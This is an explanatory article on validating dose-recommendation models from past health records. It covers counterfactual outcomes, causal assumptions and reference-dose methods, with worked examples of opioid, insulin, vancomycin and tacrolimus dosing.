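# Validating dose recommendations against outcomes that were never observed

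## What is being validated, and what is missing from the records?

A dose-recommendation model is a computer program that uses information about a patient, such as age, weight, kidney function and type of operation, to recommend a drug dose. Researchers have built such models for opioid painkillers, anaesthetics and warfarin, a drug against blood clots whose best dose can range from 10 to 100 mg a week depending on the patient, according to Zhu, Lu and colleagues in *Kernel Assisted Learning for Personalized Dose Finding* (2020). Before such a model is used on patients, its developers often test it on past health records, which contain the dose a clinician chose and what happened afterwards. When the model would have chosen a different dose, the records don't contain the outcome of that dose, so the test has to rely on an estimate.

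For example, an 80 kg man has his gallbladder removed. Shortly before the operation ends, the anaesthetist gives him 6 mg of morphine to control his pain for the first hours after he wakes. He wakes in moderate pain, 5 on the usual scale from 0 to 10, and a nurse gives him more morphine as a rescue treatment. A year later, a research team runs a dosing model on his record, and the model recommends 10 mg. Here 6 mg is the administered dose and 10 mg is the recommended dose.

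The man's pain is decent evidence that 6 mg was too little, but much weaker evidence about the model's higher dose of 10 mg. On 10 mg he might have woken comfortable, or nauseated and so drowsy that his breathing slowed, or in much the same pain, because morphine does little for some kinds of pain. He received 6 mg, so nobody observed how he would have responded to 10 mg, and nobody can now.

A randomised trial would avoid this problem by giving some patients the model's dose and others the usual one, but such trials can be costly or infeasible, as Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*. Outside a trial, a clinician cannot ethically prescribe a drug just to see what it does, as Weisenthal argues in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025). Records are also large. The Danish OPIAID project, which is developing a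 model for this end-of-surgery opioid dose, trains on 1.1 million procedures but plans to recruit 656 patients for external validation, according to the protocol by Karlsen, Sunde and colleagues (2025), *External Validation of an Algorithm to Guide Opioid Administration*. Slowed breathing and other rare harms barely show up among a few hundred people.

### Writing down the missing outcome

Statisticians write $Y(d)$ for the outcome a patient would have at dose $d$. The man's record contains $Y(6)$ but not $Y(10)$, which is a counterfactual outcome, the outcome under a dose he did not get. Andersen, Karlsen and colleagues (2025), who developed OPIAID, similarly describe their target, the optimal end-of-surgery dose, as something "that did not occur", because the patients in their data received the standard of care (*Causal Machine Learning for Patient-Level Intraoperative Opioid Dose Prediction*).

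Validating a dose recommendation requires a defined outcome, and for an opioid this means judging how to weigh pain relief against side effects. Andersen and colleagues use a score $U = -(w_{pain}P + w_{side}S)$, where $P$ is predicted pain, $S$ is the predicted severity of side effects such as nausea, sedation and slowed breathing, and the weights set how much each one matters. Higher scores are better. Changing the weights can change the best dose for the same patient.

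Each patient has a dose-response curve, which plots $Y(d)$ against every possible dose $d$. A patient's record contains only one point on that curve, the outcome at the dose the patient received. *Heterogeneous Responses to Continuous Treatments* (2024) illustrates this with simulated patients whose full curves are known. Because real patients' full curves are not observed, researchers usually work with averages, either $E[Y(d)]$ for a whole population or $E[Y(d) \mid X = x]$ for patients with characteristics $x$.

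A dosing rule, written $\pi$, maps characteristics to a dose. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions, calls it a policy. The value of the rule is the average outcome if every patient received the dose it assigns:

$$V(\pi) = E[Y(\pi(X))].$$

For our patient $\pi(x)$ is 10 mg, so his contribution to the value is precisely the number nobody has.

### Three different claims

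"We validated the model" can mean quite different things, as an invented example shows. Suppose we knew the man's recovery score at every dose, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher is better, and it was 4 at 6 mg, 7 at 8 mg and 6 at 10 mg. Suppose also that the model had predicted a score of 8 at the dose it recommended.

If the claim is that the model finds the patient's best dose, it missed by 2 mg, as did the anaesthetist, so the two tie. If the claim is that the model correctly predicts the outcome under the recommended dose, it failed, because its prediction was 2 points too high. If the claim is that following the rule gives better results on average, this patient counts in the rule's favour, because following it would have raised his score from 4 to 6.

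Under the OPIAID protocol, Karlsen and colleagues will test whether the algorithm's doses or the clinicians' doses are closer to an "optimal dose", which a fixed set of rules calculates from how the patient responded. The comparison can only be as good as this reference dose. As the example shows, it also treats 2 mg too much and 2 mg too little as equal errors, though one may be worse than the other.

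Predicted outcomes can be checked only at the doses patients actually received. A model can forecast those outcomes well and still be wrong about the difference in outcomes between 6 mg and 10 mg, which is the only thing the recommendation depends on. Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025) warn in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* that a component model that is more accurate on held-out patients can lead to worse estimates of treatment effects and a worse treatment policy.

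Gutman and colleagues prefer to judge a recommendation system by average outcomes. They concede that nobody can estimate the true effect for every patient, but argue that this is often unnecessary. Where no clear guideline exists, they consider it enough that following the system would improve average outcomes over current practice. This aim is more modest and easier to reach, but a good average can hide a group of patients whom the recommendations harm, which is serious with a drug that can stop people breathing.

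The value $V(\pi)$ also assumes that everyone follows the rule. Yang and colleagues distinguish this case from those in which clinicians modify recommendations or patients never receive the intended treatment. They study a yes-or-no treatment, but the same distinction applies to doses. Clinicians' overrides can improve the results of a poor rule or worsen those of a good one, so a favourable $V(\pi)$ does not establish what will happen once the model is in use.

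### What "never given" can mean

Whenever the model and the clinician disagree, the patient never received the recommended dose. This is the mildest form of the problem, because similar patients may have received it. If other men of similar age, weight and health had the same operation and got about 10 mg, their outcomes are evidence of how this man would have done at that dose.

There is good reason to expect such people to exist, at least for opioids, because a patient's dose depends partly on the anaesthetist and the hospital. Tran, Wetterslev and colleagues, in *Intraoperative opioid administrations, rescue doses in the post-anaesthesia care unit*, put standard cases to anaesthesia staff across Denmark, one of them an 80 kg man having his gallbladder out. The median dose ranged from 0.12 to 0.38 mg of morphine equivalents per kilogram across the cases, and respondents chose widely different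 doses for the same patient. A follow-up analysis of the survey, Tran, Wetterslev and colleagues (2026), *The Influence of Profession, Experience and Geographical Region*, found that respondents in the North Denmark Region chose 0.07 mg/kg more than the national average. For an 80 kg patient that is 5.6 mg, more than the gap between our anaesthetist and our model. These are questionnaire answers, but recorded doses in the United States vary too. Burns, Hilliard and colleagues (2024), in *Variation in Intraoperative Opioid Administration by Patient, Clinician, and Hospital Contribution*, studied 1,011,268 operations at 46 hospitals. After adjustment for patient characteristics, about 12% of the variation in opioid dose was between anaesthesiologists and 14% between hospitals.

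Validation is harder when no similar patient received the recommended dose. Gutman and colleagues point out that clear guidelines cause this, because if everyone follows them, similar patients nearly always get the same treatment and the data contain no responses to anything else. Continuous doses make the problem worse. With finite data, some doses will almost certainly be missing for patients with any given set of characteristics, according to *Scalable Sensitivity and Uncertainty Analysis for Causal-Effect Estimates of Continuous-Valued Interventions* (2022). If our patient were 85 with failing kidneys, the database might contain many 10 mg doses but none given to anyone like him.

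The hardest case is a dose that nobody in the data received. If the records come from a hospital whose protocol caps the end-of-surgery dose at 10 mg and a model recommends 14 mg, matching and reweighting cannot help. Any statement about 14 mg has to come from outside the records, either from pharmacology or from an assumption about how the dose-response curve continues past the highest observed dose.

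### Three assumptions that turn records into evidence

Estimating a counterfactual outcome from other patients' outcomes requires assumptions, and nearly every method relies on the same three. Let $D$ be the administered dose, $X$ the recorded characteristics and $Y$ the recorded outcome.

Consistency means that the recorded outcome is the outcome belonging to the recorded dose, so if $D = d$, then $Y = Y(d)$. It fails whenever one number covers different treatments. *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* (2026) gives hidden variation in dose strength as an example. In the Danish survey by Tran and colleagues, 72% of those who preferred fentanyl started it during or shortly after the induction of anaesthesia and topped it up during surgery. Converted to morphine equivalents, a patient's total fentanyl dose might equal one injection of morphine just before waking, although the treatments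 differ. Consistency also requires that one patient's dose not affect another's outcome. This could fail if a heavily sedated patient kept the only recovery nurse busy while the next patient waited for pain relief.

The assumption of no unmeasured confounding is that among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of dose is unrelated to how they would have fared on any given dose: $Y(d) \perp D \mid X$. Our patient's 6 mg is 0.075 mg/kg, below every median end-of-surgery dose in the Danish survey. The anaesthetist may be cautious by habit, or she may have noticed that he was slow to start breathing on his own, held back for that reason, and written nothing down. If anaesthetists generally hold back for unrecorded reasons like this, the patients in the database who got 10 mg are the ones who looked robust, and their good results make the higher dose look better than it is.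 This bias is called confounding by indication. Weisenthal stresses that data alone cannot verify the assumption, and Gutman and colleagues add that the bias can persist however large the sample grows, so a very precise estimate from a million records may still be wrong.

Overlap means that patients of every kind had a real chance of receiving each dose. Zhu and colleagues write it as $p(d \mid x) \geq c$ for some $c > 0$, at every dose $d$ in the safe range and all patient characteristics $x$. A hospital that never gives more than 5 mg of morphine to patients with severe kidney disease violates it for those patients at 10 mg. *Doubly robust pointwise confidence intervals for a monotonic continuous treatment effect curve* (2025) notes that overlap is harder to satisfy for a continuous dose than for a yes-or-no treatment. Testing one particular dosing rule, though, requires overlap only at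 the doses that rule assigns.

With the assumptions in place, Zhu and colleagues get from the unobservable value to something computable in a few steps:

$$V(\pi) = E_X\big[E\{Y(\pi(X)) \mid X\}\big] = E_X\big[E\{Y(\pi(X)) \mid D = \pi(X), X\}\big] = E_X\big[E\{Y \mid D = \pi(X), X\}\big].$$

The expression on the left groups patients by their characteristics, which is only arithmetic. The middle expression narrows each group to those who received the recommended dose, which is valid if there is no unmeasured confounding. By consistency, we can then replace the counterfactual outcome with the recorded outcome $Y$. Overlap ensures that the narrowed groups are not empty. For our patient, the formula replaces his missing $Y(10)$ with the average outcome of similar patients who got 10 mg. Few people will have received exactly the recommended dose, so Zhu and colleagues also use patients with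 similar doses and characteristics, giving more weight to the closest matches.

### Why predicting the clinician's dose is a different test

A much easier test, which needs none of these assumptions, is to check how often the model's dose matches the clinician's. Every record includes the administered dose, so no data is missing for this test. But a model that always matched the clinician would have recommended the same 6 mg for our patient, and he would have woken in the same pain.

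In Weisenthal's formal account, a model trained to imitate clinicians minimises the distance between its choices and those in the data, without taking patients' outcomes into account. If a medical community treats a disease badly, a model that imitates it accurately will do the same. Weisenthal grants that imitation still has some value as a guard against large departures from accepted practice. A model that recommends 60 mg where everyone gives 6 mg is probably wrong.

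*Clinical Evaluation of an AI-Assisted Decision Support System for General Anesthesia Management* (2026) shows how little agreement with clinicians can establish about the quality of a system's recommendations. The study used the records of 1,008 operations at six Chinese hospitals to compare a system's drug adjustments with those of the anaesthesiologists. Overall agreement was 73.3%, but it fell to 26.3% when propofol, the main anaesthetic, was excluded. Even for propofol, when both the system and the anaesthesiologist made an adjustment, they disagreed in almost a third of cases about whether to raise or lower the rate. The study could not determine whose choice was better in those cases. Its discussion section acknowledges that high agreement does not establish safety, and uses the term "ground truth fallacy" for treating past human decisions as the correct answer. The system kept strictly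 to fixed blood-pressure limits while the anaesthesiologists tolerated lower pressures, so following guidelines may have lowered its agreement score.

Forecasting how much opioid a patient will need has a related weakness, because recorded consumption partly reflects how readily staff give the drug. It is also difficult, and the systematic review *Decision support tools for adjusting perioperative opioid dosing* found that existing prediction models explained between 10% and 31% of the variation.

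Very high agreement can even be a sign of a problem with the validation. Gutman and colleagues treat a model that predicts the clinician's choice perfectly as a warning that overlap is missing. If recorded characteristics fully determined every dose given, all patients like our man would have received 6 mg, and the records would hold no evidence about 10 mg.

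## How is a patient's best dose worked out after the fact?

Because agreement with the clinician is a poor measure of a dose recommendation's quality, many researchers estimate which dose would have been best for the patient and check whether the clinician or the model came closer to it. Most patients never received this reference dose, so researchers infer it from how the patient responded to the dose given. A patient who woke in pain probably needed more, and one who woke barely breathing needed less, but it is hard to determine how much more or less.

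### Correcting the administered dose

The Danish OPIAID project plans to build its reference doses from what happens in the first two hours after surgery: pain, side effects and rescue treatment. Andersen and colleagues describe three ways of doing this, using the records of 895,000 operations in the Capital Region of Denmark and Zealand between 2017 and 2023. (Karlsen and colleagues, writing about the same project, count 1.1 million procedures.)

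The simplest way is to adjust the administered dose using a set of rules based on the patient's response. Andersen and colleagues give the example of adding 2 mg of morphine, or the equivalent in another opioid, if the patient had moderate pain in the first hour. The man who had his gallbladder removed received 6 mg and woke with a pain score of 5, which is moderate, so his reference dose would be 8 mg. The anaesthetist's 6 mg and the model's 10 mg are equally close to it, each 2 mg away.

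The tie depends on the step being 2 mg. If the rule had added 3 mg, the reference dose would have been 9 mg, and the model would have missed by 1 mg and the anaesthetist by 3 mg. In general, if the clinician gave $d$, the model recommended $m$ and the rule adds $s$, the clinician's error is $|s|$ and the model's error is $|m-(d+s)|$. The model comes closer whenever $m$ lies between $d$ and $d+2s$. With a 2 mg step, any recommendation between 6 and 10 mg is closer to the reference dose than the anaesthetist's 6 mg.

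This also means that the model can have a smaller error than the clinician only on patients whose treatment went badly. If the man had woken comfortable and alert, the rules would presumably have left his dose at 6 mg. The anaesthetist's error would then have been zero and the model's 4 mg, even if 10 mg would have suited him equally well. Treatment often goes badly, since Andersen and colleagues put the share of surgical patients who have pain or opioid side effects within a day at 30 to 60%, but the score still depends on the mix of patients as well as on the model.

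Karlsen and colleagues will apply such rules to a new cohort of 656 adults (700 according to Andersen and colleagues) who will need an opioid at the end of surgery under general anaesthesia and then go to a recovery room. The study leaves out patients whose nerve block already numbs the whole surgical site. Staff will record pain on arrival, before each opioid dose and at discharge, along with a list of side effects with fixed definitions. Slowed breathing, for instance, counts if the patient needs naloxone, the drug that reverses opioids. It also counts if the nurse suspects the opioid and the patient takes fewer than 10 breaths a minute, or has an oxygen saturation below 90%, for at least 10 minutes. A program then calculates the reference dose. It uses extra rules for fentanyl because anaesthetists usually give it in several portions during the operation, so the last portion is only part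 of the treatment.

In August 2025, Andersen and colleagues had no results to report from any of their methods and little earlier work to build on. None of the prediction models reviewed in *Decision support tools for adjusting perioperative opioid dosing* provided guidance on the best dose.

### Taking the reference dose from a model or from the recovery room

OPIAID's causal method uses predictions instead of rules. Andersen and colleagues train eight kinds of model, from logistic regression to neural networks, to predict pain and side effects from the dose and the patient's characteristics. They use 80% of the records for training and 15% for testing, and hold back 5% for a final check. For each patient, the method then scores a range of doses with the utility function described earlier and selects the dose with the highest score.

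Suppose the predictions for our patient were as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Dose | Predicted pain | Predicted side effects | Score, equal weights | Score, side effects at half weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mg | 5 | 1 | −6 | −5.5 |
| 8 mg | 3.5 | 1.5 | −5 | −4.25 |
| 10 mg | 2.5 | 3 | −5.5 | −4 |
| 12 mg | 2 | 5 | −7 | −4.5 |

With equal weights on pain and side effects, the patient's best dose is 8 mg, and the model under test ties with the anaesthetist. If side effects count half as much as pain, the same patient's best dose is 10 mg, and the model gets a perfect score.

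This method gives no independent check on the OPIAID algorithm, because the algorithm chooses its recommendations by the same calculation. If the model underestimates how much morphine slows this man's breathing, the recommended dose and the reference dose will agree, but both will be too high. The rules avoid this problem only if nobody trains the model on them. Andersen and colleagues plan to test the best two of their three methods on the new cohort, where the rules supply the reference dose. If the rule-based method is one of the two, it will have an advantage over clinicians who never saw the rules.

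The remaining OPIAID method avoids weighing pain against side effects by using a single measure, the time a patient needs in the recovery room. Andersen and colleagues count the minutes from arrival until the patient meets the discharge criteria, not until the patient leaves, because a patient who is ready may wait a long time for a porter. They will also look at how well patients walk over the following days. They do not explain how to get from a recovery time to a dose. The obvious way is to find the dose at which similar patients were ready soonest, but comparing patients requires assuming no unmeasured confounding, just as the causal models do. Patients who are bleeding or have low blood pressure also stay longer, whatever their opioid dose.

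Part of the same group is testing whether a combined score reflects what matters to patients. In *The OPI•AID Zone Tool as a composite outcome*, Karlsen, Tran and colleagues (2024) propose plotting each patient's pain score against a side-effect score and dividing the plot into five zones. They plan a pilot with 200 patients to check whether the zone predicts patients' own ratings of their health, the quality of their recovery and the time until they are ready for discharge. They will also check whether it predicts these better than pain or side effects alone. A good result would support combining pain and side effects in one score, but it would not show which dose would have moved a given patient to a better zone.

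### Asking experts who know how it turned out

Another approach is to show specialists the full record, including what happened after each dose, and ask them what they would have given. Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, used this method to test GLUCOSE, a program that recommends an insulin dose every hour during the first day after heart surgery. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which is linked to more infections and deaths, and too much can push it dangerously low. The team trained the program on 5,228 patients from one hospital, then tested it on 920 others from that hospital and 649 from a database covering many American hospitals.

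The expert comparison used 10 patients picked at random from each of the two test sets. Two endocrinologists, each with more than ten years of experience, saw the full day of data for all 20 patients, including the insulin the treating clinicians gave and the blood sugar that followed. They each chose an insulin dose for every hour, and the average of their two doses was the reference dose. GLUCOSE had only the data available up to each hour, as the treating clinicians did.

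Six other clinicians then did the same exercise with the same hindsight. Desman and colleagues measured everybody's mean absolute error, which is the average distance from the reference dose in units of insulin per hour:

| Who chose the doses | With hindsight? | Same hospital | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUCOSE | No | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| Treating clinicians | No | 1.97 | 2.24 |
| Senior heart-surgery intensivists | Yes | 0.82 | 1.58 |
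| Junior heart-surgery intensivists | Yes | 1.15 | 2.15 |
| Nurse practitioners | Yes | 1.23 | 2.28 |

GLUCOSE's doses were closer to the endocrinologists' than the treating clinicians' doses were, both in the hospital that supplied the training data and in the other hospitals, and both differences were statistically significant. In the original hospital, GLUCOSE's error was less than half the clinicians', a large gap given that the average dose there was only 2.2 units an hour. In the other hospitals, its error was 15% lower, or about a third of a unit. That is small compared with the disagreement among experts, since even the senior intensivists were 1.58 units away from the endocrinologists in those hospitals. The nurse practitioners, who knew how each patient's day went, came much closer to the endocrinologists than the treating clinicians did in the original hospital, but no closer in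 the others. Part of the error probably reflects a difference in habits between endocrinologists and everyone else.

Insulin has a further complication, because each dose affects what the next one should be. Suppose the endocrinologists would have given 2 units at ten o'clock instead of the recorded 5. The patient's blood sugar at noon would then have been higher than the record shows, and the right noon dose would have been different too. But the noon reading they saw followed the 5 units. Unless they re-estimated the rest of the day after each change, their reference doses after the first correction are based on readings the patient would not have had.

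Desman and colleagues also had two more senior intensivists rate all the dosing schemes for safety, effectiveness and acceptability, without knowing who or what had produced them. GLUCOSE scored as well as or better than every human scheme, including those of the two endocrinologists. This casts doubt on measuring error by distance from the endocrinologists' doses. The ratings are probably better evidence than the distances, though they are still opinions about what the doses would have done.

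Larger panels make it possible to compare how much a program's recommendations differ from the physicians' with how much the physicians differ from each other. Nimri (2018) gave 26 physicians from 16 centres the same three weeks of records from 15 young people with type 1 diabetes. The physicians adjusted the patients' insulin pump settings, and Nimri compared their changes with those of an automated system. *Comparison of insulin dose adjustments* covers a similar exercise with 20 physicians, and starts from the premise that a decision support system has to be no worse than experts in the field. That is a reasonable minimum, but a system that meets it may share the experts' mistakes.

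GLUCOSE has two other retrospective results that do not depend on the panel. Desman and colleagues used a form of off-policy evaluation to estimate the average total reward per patient over the day if the program had chosen every dose. For the 920 patients from the original hospital, the average was 0.0 for GLUCOSE and −1.29 for the clinicians. But they had trained 200 versions of the program and kept the one that did best on those same patients, which biases the estimate upward. In the other hospitals the averages were −0.63 and −1.02, so GLUCOSE's advantage shrank from 1.29 to 0.39.

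Part of GLUCOSE's advantage comes from the reward, which is highest for blood sugar between 140 and 180 mg/dL and falls off on both sides. A blood sugar of 100 scores −0.49 and one of 200 scores −0.40, even though the study defines good control as 70 to 180. Clinicians who accepted 100 therefore lost points. GLUCOSE's doses differed most from the clinicians' at a blood sugar of around 140, where clinicians gave about 6 units of insulin and GLUCOSE recommended fewer than 2. This gap seems to reflect different targets at least as much as different ways of reaching them.

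The other result comes from a concordance analysis. Clinicians gave exactly the recommended dose 27.3% of the time in the original hospital and 20.3% elsewhere. Patients whose daily insulin total was close to the recommended one spent the most time with their blood sugar in range, and this held for both sexes, across racial groups and with or without diabetes. This is encouraging, but patients whose blood sugar hardly moves need little insulin, so the program and the clinician will easily agree on their doses. The measure also lets hourly differences cancel out, so 3 units too many in one hour and 3 too few in the next count as perfect agreement.

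### Judging each event by what happened next

A reference dose can be a direction instead of a number. In *iDECIDE*, Groat (2017) tested a program of the same name that recommends mealtime insulin to people with type 1 diabetes, and judged each recommendation only by its direction. Insulin pumps already contain a calculator for this. It divides the carbohydrate in the meal by the amount one unit of insulin covers, adds a correction if blood sugar is off target and subtracts insulin still active from earlier doses. iDECIDE also allowed for alcohol and exercise.

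Thirty-one people joined the study and recorded their exercise and drinking for 30 days. The records of 15 of them were complete enough to use, as Groat, Grando and colleagues (2017), in *A Methodology to Compare Insulin Dosing Recommendations in Real-Life Settings*, report. Groat paired each mealtime dose with the first blood sugar reading about three hours later. If the reading was too high, the larger of the two recommendations won, and if it was too low, the smaller one won. If it was on target, the smaller one also won, because it carried less risk of low blood sugar. Two doses within 10% of each other counted as the same. These are the 2,104 events in which the participant had followed the pump:

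| Blood sugar after three hours | Which dose wins | iDECIDE larger | iDECIDE smaller | Same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below target | Smaller | 27 | 28 | 152 |
| On target | Smaller | 56 | 60 | 162 |
| Above target | Larger | 406 | 212 | 1,001 |

iDECIDE won 23% of the events and the pump 14%, and the rest were ties. Groat took this as support for the program, but the rules do a lot of the work here. Sixty of iDECIDE's wins are events in which the pump's dose had brought the patient exactly where they should be and iDECIDE would have given less. If those go to the pump, the score is 21% to 17%.

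The rule for high readings is a bigger problem. Blood sugar ended above target in 77% of events, and in all of these the rule counts any larger dose as a win, however much larger it is. A program that always recommended double the pump's dose would have won 77% of the events and lost 23%, far ahead of iDECIDE, even though its doses would have put people in hospital. The most worrying events are those in which blood sugar ended too low. In these, iDECIDE would have given more insulin 27 times and less 28 times, which is no better than chance.

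The results for exercise follow the same pattern. The pump made no recommendation for exercise to compare with, so Groat checked only whether iDECIDE's advice pointed in the right direction. It did in 75% of 235 events, including 87% of those with high blood sugar after exercise and 10 of the 27 with low blood sugar.

Matching an outcome to a dose is also difficult. In one of Groat's examples, a participant ate 50 g of carbohydrate at 19:40 and took 2.5 units of insulin. At 22:40 the reading was 161 mg/dL, above the participant's target of 85 to 120, so by the rules the dose was too small. But the participant had eaten another 40 g at 20:45 with only half a unit of insulin, which must have caused some of the rise. Groat acknowledges that many events followed each other too closely to be treated as separate.

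The records contained enough information to calculate a reference dose, not just whether the dose should have been higher or lower. A pump's settings include a correction factor, the amount by which one unit of insulin lowers that person's blood sugar, which was 95 mg/dL for this participant. Lowering blood sugar from 161 to 120 mg/dL would have taken another 41/95, or about 0.4 units, for a reference dose of 2.9 units. A recommendation of 5 units would have been further from that dose than the 2.5 units the participant took. The second meal would still distort this estimate.

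Even the established calculators have modest effects on patients, which leaves little room for one to be much better than another. *The effect of bolus advisors on glycaemic parameters in adults with diabetes* (Brok, 2024) pooled ten studies and found that the calculators lowered HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, by 0.11 percentage points. They did not reduce episodes of low blood sugar.

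### Scaling the dose from a blood level

For some drugs, arithmetic gives the answer. If the body clears a drug at a rate proportional to the amount in the blood, then doubling the dose doubles the blood level. The reference dose is then

$$D_{ref} = D_{given} \times \frac{C_{target}}{C_{measured}},$$

where $C$ is the level that clinicians aim for or measure.

Vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys, is an example. Clinicians often aim for a total exposure over 24 hours, measured as the area under the curve of the blood level, of 400 to 600 mg·h/L. Suppose a patient receives 2,000 mg a day and the measured exposure is 700, which is too high. If exposure is proportional to dose, a daily dose of 2,000 × 500/700, or about 1,430 mg, would have reached 500, the middle of the range. Any daily dose between about 1,140 and 1,710 mg would have been acceptable. If a model had recommended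 1,250 mg, the predicted exposure would be 700 × 1,250/2,000, or about 440, so the recommendation would pass.

The method is much the same for tacrolimus, which helps prevent transplant patients from rejecting their new organ. Clinicians usually measure its blood level just before the next dose. If 3 mg twice a day gives a level of 6 ng/mL and the target is 8 ng/mL, the reference dose is 4 mg twice a day.

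Scaling works because it assumes the dose-response curve is a straight line that starts at zero. Infinitely many curves pass through the single point in a patient's record, but only one such line does, so that point determines the level at every other dose. The method uses no data from other patients, so it doesn't need the assumption of no unmeasured confounding.

Scaling a dose from a measured level works only if the level rises in proportion to the dose. The patient must also have taken the drug long enough for the level to settle, and nothing that affects clearance may have changed since the measurement. A transplant patient who starts certain antifungal drugs will clear tacrolimus much more slowly, so a level from the week before can't be used for scaling. For some drugs, the level is never proportional to the dose. The body can break down only a limited amount of phenytoin, an epilepsy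 drug, per day. If a patient can eliminate at most 500 mg a day and has a level of 6 mg/L on 300 mg a day, scaling to a target of 15 mg/L gives 750 mg a day. That is more than the patient can eliminate, so the level would keep climbing until it became toxic. The correct dose is about 395 mg a day, assuming elimination runs at half its maximum when the level is 4 mg/L, which is a typical value.

Scaling shows which dose would have reached the target blood level, but other evidence is needed to show that reaching it improves the outcomes patients care about. Morphine after surgery has no agreed target level, and pain doesn't fall in proportion to the dose, so nobody can work out our patient's best dose by scaling from a pain score of 5 out of 10.

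### When the patient eventually received the right dose

With many drugs, the clinician starts with a low dose, checks the effect and adjusts until the dose is right. This is called titration, and it makes the reference dose much easier to find, because it is the dose the patient ended up on. Someone with an underactive thyroid might start on 50 micrograms of levothyroxine a day, move to 75 and then stay at 100 because the blood test is normal, which makes 100 micrograms the reference dose. A model that recommended 100 on the first day would have saved months of adjustment, and one that recommended 150 would have been wrong. Warfarin's stable dose is the same kind of reference.

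Here the outcome under the reference dose is known, because the patient took that dose and, according to the record, it worked. The outcome of starting on that dose was not observed, but for a slow-acting drug taken for years, this leaves less unknown than the other methods do. Patients who stopped taking the drug or had a serious complication before reaching a steady dose have no reference dose, so they are left out of the comparison.

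Opioids after surgery fall somewhere in between. Folkersen, Rasmussen and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Related Predictors of Opioid Use, Pain and Opioid-Related Adverse Events*, note that clinicians typically titrate them, often relying on intuition or expertise. Suppose the nurse gave our patient another 4 mg in the recovery room and he then became comfortable. The 10 mg total would match the model's recommendation exactly, but it may be more than he needed. Some of the original 6 mg had worn off by the time he got the 4 mg, so a smaller total might have been enough if he had received it all at once. Titration also only works upwards, because a nurse can't take morphine back. If he had received 12 mg and slept heavily through the first two hours, his record would contain no rescue treatment and no sign of whether 8 mg would have been enough.

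## When is the reference dose itself wrong?

Unless a patient settled on a dose that worked, the reference dose is inferred from the response to a different dose. Errors in that inference can make a model look better or worse than it is. The largest error comes from the size of the correction applied to the dose the patient received.

### Why the reference stays close to the clinician's dose

Suppose that a patient's pain falls in a straight line as the opioid dose rises:

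$$Y = a - b\,d + \varepsilon.$$

Here $Y$ is the pain score, $d$ is the administered dose, $a$ is the pain the patient would have without opioids, $b$ is the number of points by which each milligram lowers the score, and $\varepsilon$ is noise from everything else that affects it. The equation is invented for illustration, and real dose-response curves flatten out. If staff aim for a score of $T$, the truly best dose is $d^* = (a-T)/b$.

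A correction rule adds $k$ milligrams for every point by which pain exceeds the target, so the reference dose is $r = d + k(Y-T)$. Substituting the first equation, and writing $a - T$ as $b\,d^*$, gives

$$r = (1-kb)\,d + kb\,d^* + k\varepsilon.$$

Apart from the noise, the reference is a mixture of the dose the clinician gave and the best dose. The product $kb$ is the share of the gap between them that the rule closes, so the reference lands on the clinician's side of the best dose if $kb$ is below 1 and overshoots it if $kb$ is above 1.

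Take the man who had his gallbladder out. Suppose his pain without any opioid would have been 8, each milligram lowers it by half a point and the target is 3, so his best dose is 10 mg. On 6 mg his pain was 5, so a rule that adds 1 mg per point gives the same 8 mg reference as before. The anaesthetist's dose and the model's 10 mg tie again, although the model is exactly right and the anaesthetist gave 4 mg too little. Other values of $k$ give other verdicts on the same two doses:

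| mg added per point ($k$) | $kb$ | Reference dose | Error of the clinician (6 mg) | Error of a perfect model (10 mg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 7 mg | 1 mg | 3 mg |
| 1 | 0.5 | 8 mg | 2 mg | 2 mg |
| 2 | 1 | 10 mg | 4 mg | 0 mg |
| 3 | 1.5 | 12 mg | 6 mg | 2 mg |

With $kb = 0.25$, the perfect model's error appears three times as large as the clinician's, and a model that recommended 7 mg would get a perfect score. Without noise, the perfect model scores worse than the clinician whenever $kb$ is below one half. With $kb = 1.5$, it scores much better than the clinician, but a model that recommended 12 mg would score better still, and too much morphine is more dangerous than too little.

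It is odd to pull the reference dose towards the administered dose, which depends so much on who gave it. MPOG, a consortium that pools anaesthesia records from many hospitals, reported in 2025 slides that the anaesthesiologist and the hospital explained 60% of the variation in opioid dose in one group of operations. Sex, age, weight, other illnesses and the length of the surgery explained less than 6%. Suppose three anaesthetists give 6, 10 and 14 mg to three identical men who all need 10 mg. With $kb = 0.5$, their reference doses are 8, 10 and 12 mg.

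### Choosing the size of the correction

The right correction is $k = 1/b$, so whoever writes the rule needs to know how much a milligram lowers pain. Associations in patient records differ even in direction. In *Association of Intraoperative Opioid Administration With Postoperative Pain and Opioid Use*, patients who received more fentanyl or hydromorphone during surgery had less pain in the recovery room and needed less opioid there. *Association Between Intra- and Postoperative Opioids in Opioid-Naïve Patients in Thoracic Surgery* found that patients who received more opioid during surgery also received more afterwards. That study counted all opioids until discharge from hospital, so both results can be true, but they would lead to very different rules.

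*The future of target-controlled infusion and new pharmacokinetic models* (Absalom and Schnider, 2025) explains why such slopes mislead. In the records of more than 4,500 patients, higher concentrations of the anaesthetic propofol were associated with a weaker effect on the brain. Anaesthetists adjusted the drug to reach a set depth of anaesthesia, so the patients who were hardest to put under got the most. Researchers call this the drug titration paradox. A slope fitted to records like these will be too small or even have the wrong sign. If $b$ is too small, $k$ is too large and the reference overshoots. If $b$ has the wrong sign, the rule would lower the dose of patients who woke in pain.

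Even the correct average slope would not suit everyone. *Genome-Wide Association Study Identifies Genetic Polymorphisms Associated with Estimated Minimum Effective Concentration* cites studies of the blood level of fentanyl at which patients ask for more. That level ranged from 0.23 to 0.99 ng/mL after orthopaedic surgery and from 0.23 to 1.18 ng/mL after open abdominal surgery. If two patients start with the same pain and one needs four times as much drug to reach the same lower level, that patient's $b$ is a quarter of the other's. A rule that is exactly right for the sensitive patient then has $kb = 0.25$ for the insensitive one. So the reference falls furthest short in people who need unusually high doses, and these are largely the people a personalised model is meant to find.

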